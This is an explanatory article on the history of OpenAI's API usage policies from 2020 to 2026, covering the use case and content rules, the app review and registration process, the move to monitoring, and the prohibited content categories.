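# OpenAI's API Usage Policies Page in 2022

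## What the page was, and when the two policies were merged

In 2022 OpenAI, the American company that makes the GPT language models, had two policies in its developer documentation for outside developers who built products on those models. The use case policy governed which applications developers could build, and the content policy governed what text the models could be used to generate. OpenAI later replaced both with a single set of usage policies. It dates the merger to 15 February 2023, though accounts of the page often put it in 2022.

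### The API and the people who built on it

An application programming interface, or API, lets one piece of software send requests to another. OpenAI released its API in private beta in June 2020, and its launch post described the interface as "text in, text out." A developer's program sent a text prompt, and the model returned text that continued the pattern. Developers could steer the output by including a few worked examples in the prompt or by training the model further on their own examples. Early users included the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet, the discussion site Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. The API's models came from the GPT-3 family, and OpenAI later added Codex, which turns plain-language instructions into code.

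By 2022 many more developers had access to the API. OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, when it already had tens of thousands of developers, and those in any supported country could then sign up and start experimenting. Not all of them were companies, and OpenAI told applicants without one to write "Personal Usage" on its form for pre-launch review, which an application had to pass before it went live. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) mentions applications for copywriting, summarising, and digesting large amounts of written feedback.

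### Rules for applications and rules for text

A company that sells access to a model can cut a customer off, which it could not do if it had published the model. OpenAI gave this control as one of its three reasons for choosing an API over an open-source release. The others were revenue and the difficulty smaller firms would have in running such large models. OpenAI said it could not predict what people would build, but could adjust access to an API afterwards if an application turned out to be harmful. Developers need written rules so that they know beforehand which uses will get them cut off, particularly if they are about to spend months on a product.

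In 2022, OpenAI and two other sellers of language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, also advised organisations to publish usage guidelines against harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes this advice as an early sign of a norm among developers of closed models.

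Policies of this type usually restrict both content and uses, because the text that passes through an API does not show who will read it or where the reader will think it came from. Those things depend on the product around the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) includes both kinds of rule in its definition, in which a developer lists the types of content that users may not generate and the domains in which they may not use the model.

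An application that writes product reviews for shops to post under the names of invented customers is objectionable because it misleads shoppers about who wrote them. A filter that searches for hatred or violence will not catch these reviews, since a sentence like "The kettle boils quickly and looks good on the counter" is harmless in itself. A rule about use can forbid the application outright. A rule about content covers acceptable products that produce objectionable output. For example, a tool for summarising documents may return a passage that glorifies violence.

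Developers on OpenAI's forum quoted rules of the first sort. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asks about a rule under which OpenAI sometimes approved summarising tools if they accepted no more than a paragraph of input (150 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one) and ran OpenAI's content filter. The limit applies to how the tool is built, regardless of the paragraph's subject. A reply in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* cites a ban on applications that mislead users into thinking that a human wrote the responses. Such an application would break the rule even if every response were polite and accurate.

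The line between the two was never clear. OpenAI's November 2021 list of prohibited content included deception and spam, which it defined as "unsolicited bulk content". Whether a message is unsolicited depends on how somebody sends it, not on its words. The invented kettle reviews could plausibly fall under deception as well as under a rule about use. OpenAI had first aimed its rules at dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. *Lessons learned* reported that real misuse was more varied, and included spam promotions for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. These examples also involved both use and content, since the spam was mostly a problem because of what people did with the text and the role-playing mostly because of what the text contained.

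### What OpenAI changed, entry by entry

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ends with a changelog of revisions since February 2021. The table below lists the ten entries up to the merger. The classifications in the right-hand column are not part of OpenAI's changelog.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | Made clearer that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not permitted | Applications |
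| 12 March 2021 | Added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case | Applications |
| 4 August 2021 | Added information on code generation | Applications |
| 15 November 2021 | Added a section on content; revised the lists of uses it almost always approved and of those it disallowed; renamed the "Use case guidelines" as "Usage guidelines" | Applications and content |
| 19 January 2022 | Simplified the rules on copywriting and on writing or editing articles | Applications |
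| 9 March 2022 | Reorganised the document as "App Review" | Approval |
| 7 June 2022 | Reorganised it again, by category of application, with requirements for each | Applications |
| 25 October 2022 | Let developers launch without waiting for approval; moved to an "outcomes-based approach"; updated its safety advice | Approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Stopped requiring registration and turned to monitoring | Approval |
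| 15 February 2023 | Combined the use case and content policies; gave more specific rules for industries it considered high risk | Applications and content |

The guidelines are older than the list's earliest entry, which dates from February 2021. OpenAI's launch post, as updated on 18 September 2020, already mentioned "usage guidelines" for developers and described a mandatory review of every application before launch. The February 2021 entry therefore clarifies a rule in an existing document.

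In 2021 OpenAI mostly added to its policies, spelling out conditions, taking account of code and, in November, writing down what content it would not allow. In 2022 it mostly rearranged and loosened them. The January change, which simplified the rules on articles, may have been partly due to a pilot study. OpenAI had at first feared long texts most, because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand, so it capped the length of output. The pilot study showed that these caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI disclosed this six weeks after simplifying the rules and did not link the two events, but the timing fits. The March and June revisions reorganized the document, and those of October and November dismantled the approval process around which it had been organized.

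Only two of the ten entries, those of November 2021 and February 2023, cover content. All five entries from 2022 cover applications, approval or safety advice, and none records a merger.

The changelog's entries do not appear to have been rewritten later, although OpenAI still edits the changelog in 2026. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) and a print of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) have the same ten entries, with only trivial differences in wording. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, a developer quoted the entry of 25 October 2022 word for word and asked whether it meant that people could now launch without approval. This suggests that OpenAI was publishing the entries as it made the changes.

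### The date of the merger

In the entry for 15 February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had combined "our use case and content policies into a single set". The plural refers to two policies that OpenAI had kept until then, and the surviving material from the preceding fifteen months is consistent with this.

Before November 2021 the document covered applications and was called the "use case guidelines". Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of a book from August 2021, refers readers to it by that name and advises them to read it before investing much time in an app. On 15 November 2021 OpenAI added the section on content and changed the title, which was the closest the two policies came to being merged before 2023. Three days later, in the post that ended the waiting list, OpenAI still linked separately to its "usage guidelines" and its "content guidelines", and described the content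 guidelines as clarifying what the API could be used to generate.

The two sets of rules were still separate in early 2022. *Lessons learned*, which OpenAI published on 3 March, again linked to them separately, now as "use case guidelines" and "content guidelines". The post also mentions "our content policy", apparently meaning the content guidelines. OpenAI was therefore still using the old title for the use rules more than three months after officially dropping it, and was already starting to replace "guidelines" with "policy" for the content rules. No changelog entry records that second change of name.

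The best evidence from late in the year is OpenAI's App Registration form, on which developers had to confirm that their product complied with "our use case policy". The form referred to that policy three times and never mentioned content. OpenAI also let developers launch as soon as they had submitted the form, without waiting for a reply, which matches only the two weeks or so between 25 October and 9 November 2022. So the use case policy very probably had a separate name and purpose three months before the merger.

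The content policy has a matching document, OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy*, which covers people who post or publish what the models write. It forbids them to share anything that violates "our Content Policy" and requires makers of social media applications to pass an App Review before they start. OpenAI introduced the name "App Review" in March 2022 and stopped making developers wait for approval in October, so the text probably dates from between those months.

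This evidence is somewhat weaker than the form, because people kept using the old names. A later version, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* on the company's main website, no longer has the App Review requirement but still refers to a Content Policy. In the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, one developer looks for an answer in the "use case and content policy", and another complains of a long wait for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A passing mention of the content policy is therefore not enough to date a document or to show that the policy was still in force.

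By contrast, the February 2023 text plainly merges the two policies. In the copy of that version, generating malware and hateful content is in the same list as political campaigning and the unauthorised practice of law. A notice on OpenAI's forum, *Updated OpenAI API Usage Policies*, tells developers that the policies "have been updated and consolidated" to make them clearer and more concise. The notice fits the February 2023 entry and no entry from 2022.

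The policies seem to have developed in three steps. OpenAI added a section on content to its use case document in November 2021, had separate use case and content policies during 2022, and replaced both with a single list in February 2023. The 2022 page was "consolidated" only in the weak sense that OpenAI kept the two policies together as parts of its usage guidelines.

The date of the merger comes from OpenAI's own statement. The three-step account is an interpretation, and its middle step is the least secure because it relies on the names OpenAI used in a blog post, a form and a neighbouring policy, not on the text of the page itself. The dated sources from 2021 and the copy of the 2023 version agree with the first and third steps. Only a copy of the page archived on a known date in 2022 could show whether the content policy then had its own page or was still a section under the usage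 guidelines. An archived copy from before February 2023 that showed a single combined list would disprove the account and contradict OpenAI's changelog.

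## How applications were approved, and how approval ended

Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an application to more than a handful of people. By mid-November, developers of ordinary applications no longer had to tell OpenAI about them. This was a larger change for developers than the merger of February 2023, which changed how OpenAI set out its rules.

### Review before launch

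*Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) explains the older approval procedure using a small web app called GPT Answers, which answers users' questions from a knowledge base that the developer provides.

OpenAI treated an app like this as live once it served API output to more than five people. Colleagues counted toward that number, as Tingiris notes in *Going live*, so even a private test with six users needed approval. A developer who launched without approval could lose the API key immediately and without warning, and OpenAI might block the account permanently.

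OpenAI's staff read the rule broadly. In a forum thread, a developer described a program that used GPT-3 only to work out which musician a public comment was about. The program looked the name up in its own database and then discarded the model's text, so users never saw any of it. A staff member replied that this still counted as going live and recommended a review.

According to *Exploring GPT-3*, approval helped prevent deliberate or accidental misuse and let OpenAI and the developer plan for the computing resources an app would need. When jkane asked in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?* whether reviewers cared how original a product was, an OpenAI employee answered that the primary purpose of the review was to make sure products were safe. She added that staff tried to give feedback when they refused a product, so that the developer could amend it.

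In 2020 OpenAI said its reviewers asked whether it currently supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Open-endedness was a key factor because an application that turns any prompt into large amounts of text gives a spammer nearly everything the API itself would.

Developers applied for approval through a Pre-Launch Review Request form, which required detailed answers. *Exploring GPT-3* records that it asked for a LinkedIn profile and growth plans. It also asked for the most text a user could enter and the most the model could return. OpenAI wanted a video of the application handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. It typically replied within two business days to approve the request, refuse it or ask for more information.

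Reviewers also expected safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), which counted more than 300 applications using the model, describes required measures such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or a "human in the loop". A rate limit caps how many requests a user can make in a given time, which slows down bulk spam. A human in the loop is a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it or publishes it. OpenAI was already monitoring for misuse in 2021, before it stopped reviewing applications.

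### Almost always, sometimes and never

OpenAI sorted uses into three groups, and *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives an example of each. OpenAI considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, disallowed spam, and judged social media posts case by case, depending on the sensitivity of the domain and other considerations. Even applications in the safe group had to go through review because, according to Tingiris, only the review could show whether OpenAI would allow an application.

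Tingiris placed GPT Answers in the safe group, which the guidelines called "almost-always approvable", because the app could answer only from a file the developer had written. He still planned several changes to improve its chances of approval, beginning with content filtering. He ends the book with the app ready for review and does not say whether OpenAI approved it.

For other products, it was harder to tell which group applied. Besides the paragraph limit on summarisers, developers faced a guideline, quoted in *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*, that OpenAI generally did not approve summarisers that accepted any content a user chose to submit. A developer in the thread started by jkane saw a possible way round these rules, which was to let users upload a long document as a file and then query it through a question-answering feature of the API. It was unclear whether the file would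 count as user input. The same developer could not tell whether a grey-area product was likely to pass or almost certain to fail. GPT Answers avoided the problem only because its developer supplied the file. If users had been able to upload their own, it would probably have moved into the case-by-case group.

Shevlane uses the API as an early example of what he calls structured access, in which a company keeps a model on its own servers and lets others use it under controls. Some controls are part of the model. Others, which he calls procedural use controls, are rules about who may use the model and for what, and pre-launch review was one of these. For example, a company that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away anyone who wants to build a diagnosis tool.

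A developer's application can also restrict a general model to one narrow job. Shevlane reports that OpenAI wanted to keep developers from building open-ended chatbots, but would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. The developer could build it by placing each user's question at the end of a fixed template. In his example, the template contains two mathematics questions with answers, followed by a question about the 1996 US presidential election and a polite refusal. The model continues the pattern and, with luck, refuses other questions that are not about mathematics. OpenAI could see the prompts, so in theory it could notice if the developer later made the chatbot more open-ended than promised during review.

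### From App Review to no registration

OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021 but kept the review. It said it expected to continue "streamlining the process for developers", and over the next twelve months it removed most of the process.

On 9 March 2022, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines as "App Review". The changelog entry gives no details, but a notice on the old form directs developers to a "simplified App Review form". The notice is undated, so OpenAI may have introduced the simplified form with the new name or later.

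OpenAI had published its lessons on misuse six days earlier, including the finding that limits on output length had little effect on policy violations. Readers cannot judge the size of the effect because OpenAI did not report how many violations occurred with and without the limits, or which lengths its pilot study compared, and described the number of customers involved only as small. OpenAI concluded that short texts that amplify misleading content, or increase engagement with it, could be the greater risk. If so, the maximum output length that every applicant had to state was a poor indicator of risk.

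OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of actors, whose misuse was unexpectedly varied. This variety counts somewhat against relying on review, because reviewers can ask only about dangers they have thought of, and a spammer can describe a harmless product on a form. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion in March. It listed use-case review among its ways of tracking usage, while saying that it wanted safety requirements to avoid "excessive friction".

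Three months later, OpenAI was still recommending approval to others. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which it published with Cohere and AI21 Labs on 2 June, lists "application approval prior to production access" as one option for enforcing usage guidelines, alongside rate limits, content filtering and monitoring. OpenAI dropped application approval within five months but kept monitoring.

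On 7 June OpenAI rearranged App Review into categories of application, each with its own requirements. The categories may have carried risk levels, since a developer in the thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?* thought that all chatbots were "high risk", though one developer's impression is weak evidence. The thread is undated, but a reply referred to "app review guidelines", a name that fits the months after March. The developer of GPT Answers would presumably have looked up the category for question-answering tools and met its requirements, which are unknown.

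The 25 October change was much larger, because developers could now launch as soon as they submitted a form. The surviving registration form is also far shorter than the one Tingiris's readers would have completed.

| | Pre-Launch Review Request | App Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Video of up to two minutes per feature, including a bad input | One recording of under two minutes, ideally with a voiceover |
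| Length limits | Maximum user input and model output | No question |
| Safeguards | A written account | Any that the developer wants to point out in the recording |
| Rules | Confirm having read the use case guidelines | Confirm that the product complies with the use case policy |
| End-user IDs | No question | Confirm that the application sends them |
| Launch | After approval | On submission |

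The recording had to show what the application did, which models and features of the API it used, and who it was for. OpenAI told developers not to write a script or polish the video, and asked for a description of about two sentences. Developers who could not comply with the policy had a space to explain why.

Under pre-launch review, developers confirmed that they had read the guidelines, and OpenAI decided whether the product met them. On the later registration form, developers themselves confirmed that the product met the guidelines. OpenAI still said it reviewed products built on its platform, but the review no longer delayed a launch.

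OpenAI called this an "outcomes-based approach" but did not define the phrase in the changelog. It most likely meant judging an application by what happened when people used it, rather than by design features such as a cap on tokens. The form supports this reading, since it has no questions about length. The form also required end-user IDs, which are labels sent with each request that let OpenAI tell an application's users apart. If one visitor to GPT Answers kept trying to extract abusive text, OpenAI could in principle trace the attempts to that person and leave the other users alone. Sending the labels would probably have been the only new programming GPT Answers needed.

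OpenAI dropped the registration requirement on 9 November, after fifteen days. A forum user copied its explanation into *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company believed monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". From then on, the developer of GPT Answers could presumably have opened the app to the public without sending OpenAI anything, though the use case policy still applied.

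### Months of work at risk

Some developers did not welcome the freedom to launch without prior approval. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one worried about spending months on an app and learning only after its release that they had misunderstood the rules. Another wanted OpenAI to approve ideas in principle, so that developers would not waste time and money building an app that was blocked after launch. The reply was that approval had worked that way before and had caused long delays.

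Other threads partly support the complaint about delays. The developer in *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response* waited nearly two months before someone replied that OpenAI had abolished application review the previous month. Another developer, in *Haven't received an email regarding the result*, had waited longer than the expected two days. OpenAI replied that it always answered and that the message might be in a spam folder. People whose applications went through on time had little reason to post, so these cases do not show how common long waits were.

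Pre-launch review had never fully protected developers from wasted work. They had to submit a video of the application running, so they had to build at least a working version before OpenAI decided. The rules could also change during that time, and a developer in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* complained that OpenAI had stopped allowing their application halfway through development. The new arrangement moved the risk to a later and more expensive point, when the product might already have paying customers. Developers with an approval had at least known that someone at OpenAI had looked at their product, but after November 2022 they could not assume this from the company's silence.

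Developers could still ask OpenAI for advice. The developer who had asked about getting an idea reviewed before building it reported that support staff were helping by email, and the registration form gave an address for questions about an application.

### What replaced review

In the changelog, OpenAI described its new method only as a combination of automated and manual monitoring. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a fuller account four months later. OpenAI used machine-learning and rule-based classifiers to detect content that might break the policies. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right material and studied how people were using the models. OpenAI also investigated unusual patterns in API traffic to find new kinds of abuse. It could warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who repeatedly sent prompts that broke the rules.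 If a product broke the February 2023 policies, OpenAI might first ask the developer to make changes, and could suspend or close the account after repeated or serious violations.

Monitoring has a clear advantage over a form because it shows how people use an application, not just how its developer expects them to use it. It is weaker when the harm lies outside the text, as with the invented kettle reviews. In 2021, someone reviewing the application would have asked who was going to post them and where. After registration ended, OpenAI also had no description of an application to compare with its traffic. Unusual volume may still reveal a spammer, but a small deceptive service could look much like an honest one.

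OpenAI later explained that review had rarely changed the result. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson said that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved" and that monitoring had "significantly improved" over the past year. The article gives no numbers for either claim. A high approval rate could mean that review was unnecessary, or that the published rules and the prospect of review had deterred developers with bad ideas or led them to fix their products first. TechCrunch also pointed to commercial motives. Automation reduced the work of OpenAI's review staff and allowed many more applications, when the company was under pressure to turn a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment.

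### November 2022 or March 2023

TechCrunch published that article on 1 March 2023 and reported that OpenAI would now remove its "current" pre-launch review. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* also described the change as still to come, but it repeats the spokesperson's words and credits TechCrunch for an interview with OpenAI's president, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both reports conflict with the changelog, which dates the change to October and November 2022.

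The articles covered OpenAI's announcement the same day, 1 March, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. OpenAI wrote that it had collected feedback from API customers "over the past six months" and had "made concrete changes". The listed changes include removing pre-launch review, which OpenAI said better automated monitoring had made possible. The November change falls within those six months, which began at the start of September.

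OpenAI almost certainly ended the wait for approval in October 2022 and registration in November, and publicised both changes in March. The changelog gives exact dates, and the spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had already "moved" to the new system. The March announcement is compatible with those dates but unclear on its own. Its closing paragraph refers to "the changes we announced today", and its list of changes includes a new rule on customer data that TechCrunch described as starting that morning, so a reporter could easily have taken every item to be new.

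### Approval since 2025

Ordinary applications still need no approval, but OpenAI requires it for a few uses. In the policies effective 29 October 2025, OpenAI prohibited national security and intelligence uses without its review and approval. The version effective 20 November 2026 adds law enforcement to those uses. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes these requirements as part of existing national security principles, so the company may have applied them to police customers before adding them to the usage policies. OpenAI argues in those principles that democracies need powerful AI for their defence, but that giving it to any government risks concentrating power.

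The 2026 policies also require prior approval for "model-access intermediaries", services through which third parties reach OpenAI's models directly. These services are highly open-ended, which is what worried reviewers in 2020. OpenAI exempts applications that use its models only to power their own features, and GPT Answers would be exempt.

OpenAI also still judges some uses case by case. It may exempt a particular partner from some prohibitions after considering who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It once asked every developer similar questions. An exemption covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI has approved.

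OpenAI does review applications that run inside ChatGPT. According to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), developers must submit these for review, with testing guidelines and a privacy policy, before OpenAI publishes them in its app directory. A developer could therefore put GPT Answers on a website today without asking OpenAI, but would need to pass a review to list it in ChatGPT.

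## What was prohibited: content and uses

The wording of the rules mattered more once developers could launch without OpenAI's approval, because they had to judge for themselves whether a product broke the rules. The content rules survive in OpenAI's post of 18 November 2021, which ended its waiting list and listed nine categories of prohibited text. The rules on applications survive only in pieces, mostly from 2021 or from undated forum threads, and OpenAI may have changed some of them by late 2022.

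### Nine categories of content

| Category | What OpenAI prohibited |
|---|---|
| Hate | Text that expresses, incites or promotes hatred based on identity |
| Harassment | Text intended to harass, threaten or bully an individual |
| Violence | Text that promotes or glorifies violence, or celebrates other people's suffering or humiliation |
| Self-harm | Text that promotes, encourages or depicts acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders |
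| Adult | Text meant to arouse sexual excitement or that promotes sexual services, except sex education and wellness |
| Political | Text that attempts to influence the political process, or that is for use in campaigning |
| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content |
| Deception | False or misleading text, such as attempts at fraud or disinformation |
| Malware | Text that attempts to generate ransomware, keyloggers, viruses or other harmful software |

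Small differences between the definitions could determine whether a text was prohibited. A murder scene in a crime novel does not normally glorify violence, so the violence category did not cover it. The self-harm category included text that merely depicted self-harm, so read literally, it covered a memoir about recovering from an eating disorder. OpenAI made an exception for sex education but not for such memoirs.

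OpenAI prohibited users from "knowingly generating—or allowing others to knowingly generate" any of this content. Because of the word "knowingly", users did not break this rule if the model made a mistake they were unaware of. GPT Answers, the example app from Tingiris's book, might give a customer a wrong answer. That answer would be false content, but neither the customer nor the developer would have known it was false.

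The meaning of "allowing" is less clear. If someone uses a general writing tool to produce a hateful leaflet, the tool's developer may never know about it. "Allowing" the leaflet could mean approving of such requests or merely failing to block them. OpenAI offered a free content filter to help developers follow the guidelines, so it presumably expected some precautions, but it did not promise in the post that running the filter was enough.

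A user may know what they are asking for and still not be the right person to blame. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* points out that a developer can reasonably hold someone responsible for maliciously spreading self-harm content, but not a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help.

OpenAI banned adult content because its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use", which implies that some adult content was harmless. OpenAI said that it intended to allow acceptable use within some categories as the system improved, but the February 2023 policies still banned adult content, along with adult industries and dating apps. The policies effective 20 November 2026 no longer contain a general ban on adult content, although they prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and exposing minors to sexual material.

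By March 2022 OpenAI had built its own classifiers for text that broke the content policy, and named erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm as examples. It did not mention classifiers for the other four categories. Political content, spam and deception are probably harder to detect from the text alone.

### Rules about applications

In February 2021, OpenAI clarified its ban on generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Shevlane reported a year later that OpenAI judged social media posts case by case, which seems inconsistent with the ban. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule in between, or the ban may have covered only tools that did nothing except produce posts.

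OpenAI prohibited misleading users into thinking that a person wrote the replies. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a developer who wanted to say only that a product used "AI" was told that it need not name OpenAI or GPT-3, as long as users knew that the content was not human-generated.

People who published books or stories written partly with the API also had to disclose the AI's role so clearly that no reader could miss it, for instance in a foreword. OpenAI supplied a sample statement. They could not present the text as written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, and a person had to take responsibility for it.

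The most detailed surviving rules concern chatbots. A developer in the forum thread *Safety guidance* quoted OpenAI's documentation, which ruled out flirtatious, romantic or sexual chatbots. It allowed general friendship bots in principle but set a very high bar for them. OpenAI occasionally approved other social chatbots if the developer could reliably limit the conversation to a few named topics. The same developer, who was building an open-ended chatbot called Raven, also understood that mental health and legal, medical and financial advice were off limits. Another developer replied that OpenAI was interested in exploring risky uses if experts in the field took part.

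A reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* sets out the reasons OpenAI's documentation gave for this caution. A chatbot might wrongly tell someone that they did not need emergency care, encourage gambling or self-harm, or persuade users to believe harmful things about a group of people. One developer in the thread had asked an unfiltered GPT-3 chatbot whether using certain racist words was racist, and it repeatedly answered no.

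The developer who had started the thread was not persuaded. They argued that a game character cannot mislead anyone about a medical emergency, yet the rules banned topics regardless of context. They also thought OpenAI banned romantic replies to avoid bad publicity, not because of any real risk. The point about context is good, because a rule about applications is supposed to take the surrounding product into account. The point about publicity is speculation, and OpenAI's list of risks does include individual distress, which a romantic chatbot could cause.

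### What the February 2023 text kept, added and softened

On 15 February 2023 OpenAI replaced both sets of rules with one list of disallowed uses, followed by further requirements for certain products. In the table below, "none known" means only that the surviving material contains no earlier rule on the subject.

| Subject | Earlier rule | Text of 15 February 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | Three content categories | One item | Carried over |
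| Malware | Content category | Own item | Carried over |
| Adult content | Content category | Also covers adult industries and dating apps | Widened |
| Politics | Text to influence politics or for campaigning | Campaigning or lobbying | Carried over as an activity |
| Deception and spam | Two content categories | Fraudulent or deceptive activity; spam not named | Probably merged |
| Self-harm | Content category | Not named; probably part of "high risk of physical harm" | Probably absorbed |
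| Legal, financial and health advice | Off limits for chatbots, as one developer understood it | Separate rule for each | Added or made more specific |
| Government decisions | None known | No high-risk decision-making | Added |
| Privacy | None known | No activity that violates people's privacy | Added |
| AI passing as a person | Ban on misleading users | Chatbots and other automated systems must disclose that they are AI | Became a disclosure duty |
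| Simulating a real person | None known | Consent, or a label such as "parody" | Added, partly as a disclosure duty |
| Friendship chatbots | Very high bar | Not named | Dropped |
| Tweet and Instagram generators | Ban | Not named | Dropped |

A product could offer tailored legal or financial advice if a qualified person reviewed the information. The health rule had no such exception, and OpenAI did not allow its models to be used to tell people whether they had a condition or how to treat one. Consumer products in medicine, law and finance, and products that wrote or summarised news, needed a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limitations.

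These rules were probably not entirely new. Raven's developer had already listed all three kinds of advice as forbidden topics, and OpenAI described the 2023 text in its changelog as giving "more specific guidance" on industries it had considered high risk. The new text gave developers a written condition they could meet, at least in law and finance.

The copy of the February text does not define high-risk government decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quotes a version of the policies that gives law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum as examples. That version also lists weapons development and "military and warfare" under activities with a high risk of physical harm. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, OpenAI reportedly deleted the military line in January 2024 to make partnerships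 with armed forces easier.

The change on disclosure made the rule easier to apply. Under the earlier ban, someone had to decide whether a chatbot that never mentioned AI was misleading its users. After February 2023, not mentioning AI was itself a violation. OpenAI also removed the word "knowingly" from the list of prohibitions.

OpenAI's policies effective 20 November 2026 have a single rule on professional advice. Tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence must appropriately involve a licensed professional, and nobody may build or offer tools that imply the AI itself holds credentials. The rule covers medicine, law and finance, so health products can now comply in the same way as legal and financial ones. It applies to tools for others, so people can still ask about their own symptoms or contracts. A separate rule requires human review before software automates high-stakes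 actions in areas such as credit, housing, medicine and migration.

### A campaign-email tool

In November 2021, the political category prohibited tools that wrote fundraising emails for a candidate's staff, even if every sentence was true and every recipient had signed up. Emails to people who had not signed up were also spam, and an invented story from a grateful voter would also have been deception. OpenAI did not need a separate rule about applications to prohibit these fundraising tools, because its content categories already covered them.

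The disclosure rule would not have helped the voters, because it protected only an application's end users. The users of this tool are the campaign's staff, who know that software wrote the emails. The February 2023 duty to disclose has the same gap, because it also refers to users. Customers who read a shop's invented kettle reviews are in the same position. OpenAI's later rules for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, directly prohibit generating false reviews or testimonials.

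The 2021 definition covers attempts to influence the political process, so it includes a charity's emails asking members to oppose a new road, though few people would call them campaign propaganda. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a later exception for grassroots advocacy. OpenAI had prohibited campaign content since at least November 2021, although Engadget dates the ban on political campaigning to March 2023. The changelog has no entry for March 2023, so any revision that month probably added detail to an existing ban.

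Engadget reported on a Washington Post investigation, which found that users could still easily get ChatGPT to produce political messaging that broke the rules. This is good evidence that the model did not reliably refuse such requests, but weaker evidence about the policy as a whole, because OpenAI could also act against an account after the model had written the text.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* found that nine of the 30 developers it covered, including OpenAI and Anthropic, explicitly prohibited political content. Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

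OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, and it now explains what the ban covers. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign emails are among the prohibited examples, and individually tailored messages are prohibited even if a person reviews them. Staff may use the models to draft a speech that a person will deliver, brainstorm slogans or summarise polling for internal use. The 2021 definition would have covered the speech, since it was text for campaigning. OpenAI says it limits these uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

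### A companion chatbot

OpenAI dealt with a companion chatbot two months before it published the nine categories. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported on Samantha, a warm and curious chatbot that the game designer Jason Rohrer had built with GPT-3. Other people could make chatbots through his site, Project December, and one man made a chatbot that closely imitated his dead fiancée. OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project or shut it down, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add it, and OpenAI cut off his access in September 2021.

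None of the nine categories would obviously have prohibited Samantha. Offering to listen to a lonely person is not hateful, sexual or deceptive, and users knew they were talking to software. OpenAI was concerned about possible misuse of an open-ended product, which falls under the rules on applications. The content rules would have applied only if a conversation became sexual or encouraged self-harm.

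The February 2023 text, as written, was more permissive towards friendship bots. Such a bot had to disclose that it was an AI, and the bans on adult content and dating apps limited what it could offer. The imitation of the fiancée would have needed a label such as "simulated", since she could not give consent. But the text had no rule about loneliness or dependence, so a developer could follow every rule and still build a product that kept a vulnerable user talking all night.

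In January 2024 OpenAI restored a ban in one place, its GPT Store, where it barred custom versions of ChatGPT "aimed at fostering romantic companionship", according to *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024). Users broke the rule within two days with bots that had names like "Korean Girlfriend", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check*. Any reviewer could have identified these bots by name, but a companion with a neutral name would have been much harder to spot.

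The 2026 policies do not mention companion chatbots. They prohibit sexual role-play involving minors and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, so whether a companion chatbot for adults is allowed depends on what it does.

### Broad categories and unseen enforcement

Critics of rules like these mainly complain that developers cannot tell what a broad category covers and that outsiders cannot check how a company enforces it. Raven's developer met the first problem in *Safety guidance*. An OpenAI staff member wrote that open-ended chatbots were disallowed. The developer quoted the documentation, which allowed them subject to a very high bar, and the staff member agreed that the bar would be high. The difference may not have mattered to a small developer with no prospect of clearing the bar, but a larger company deciding whether to invest would have needed to know which answer was right.

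Researchers who test whether a model can be made to break its developer's policy have a similar difficulty. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these researchers generally have no direct access to an expert ruling on whether a response violates the policy. They rely instead on an often highly imperfect substitute, such as another AI model acting as judge.

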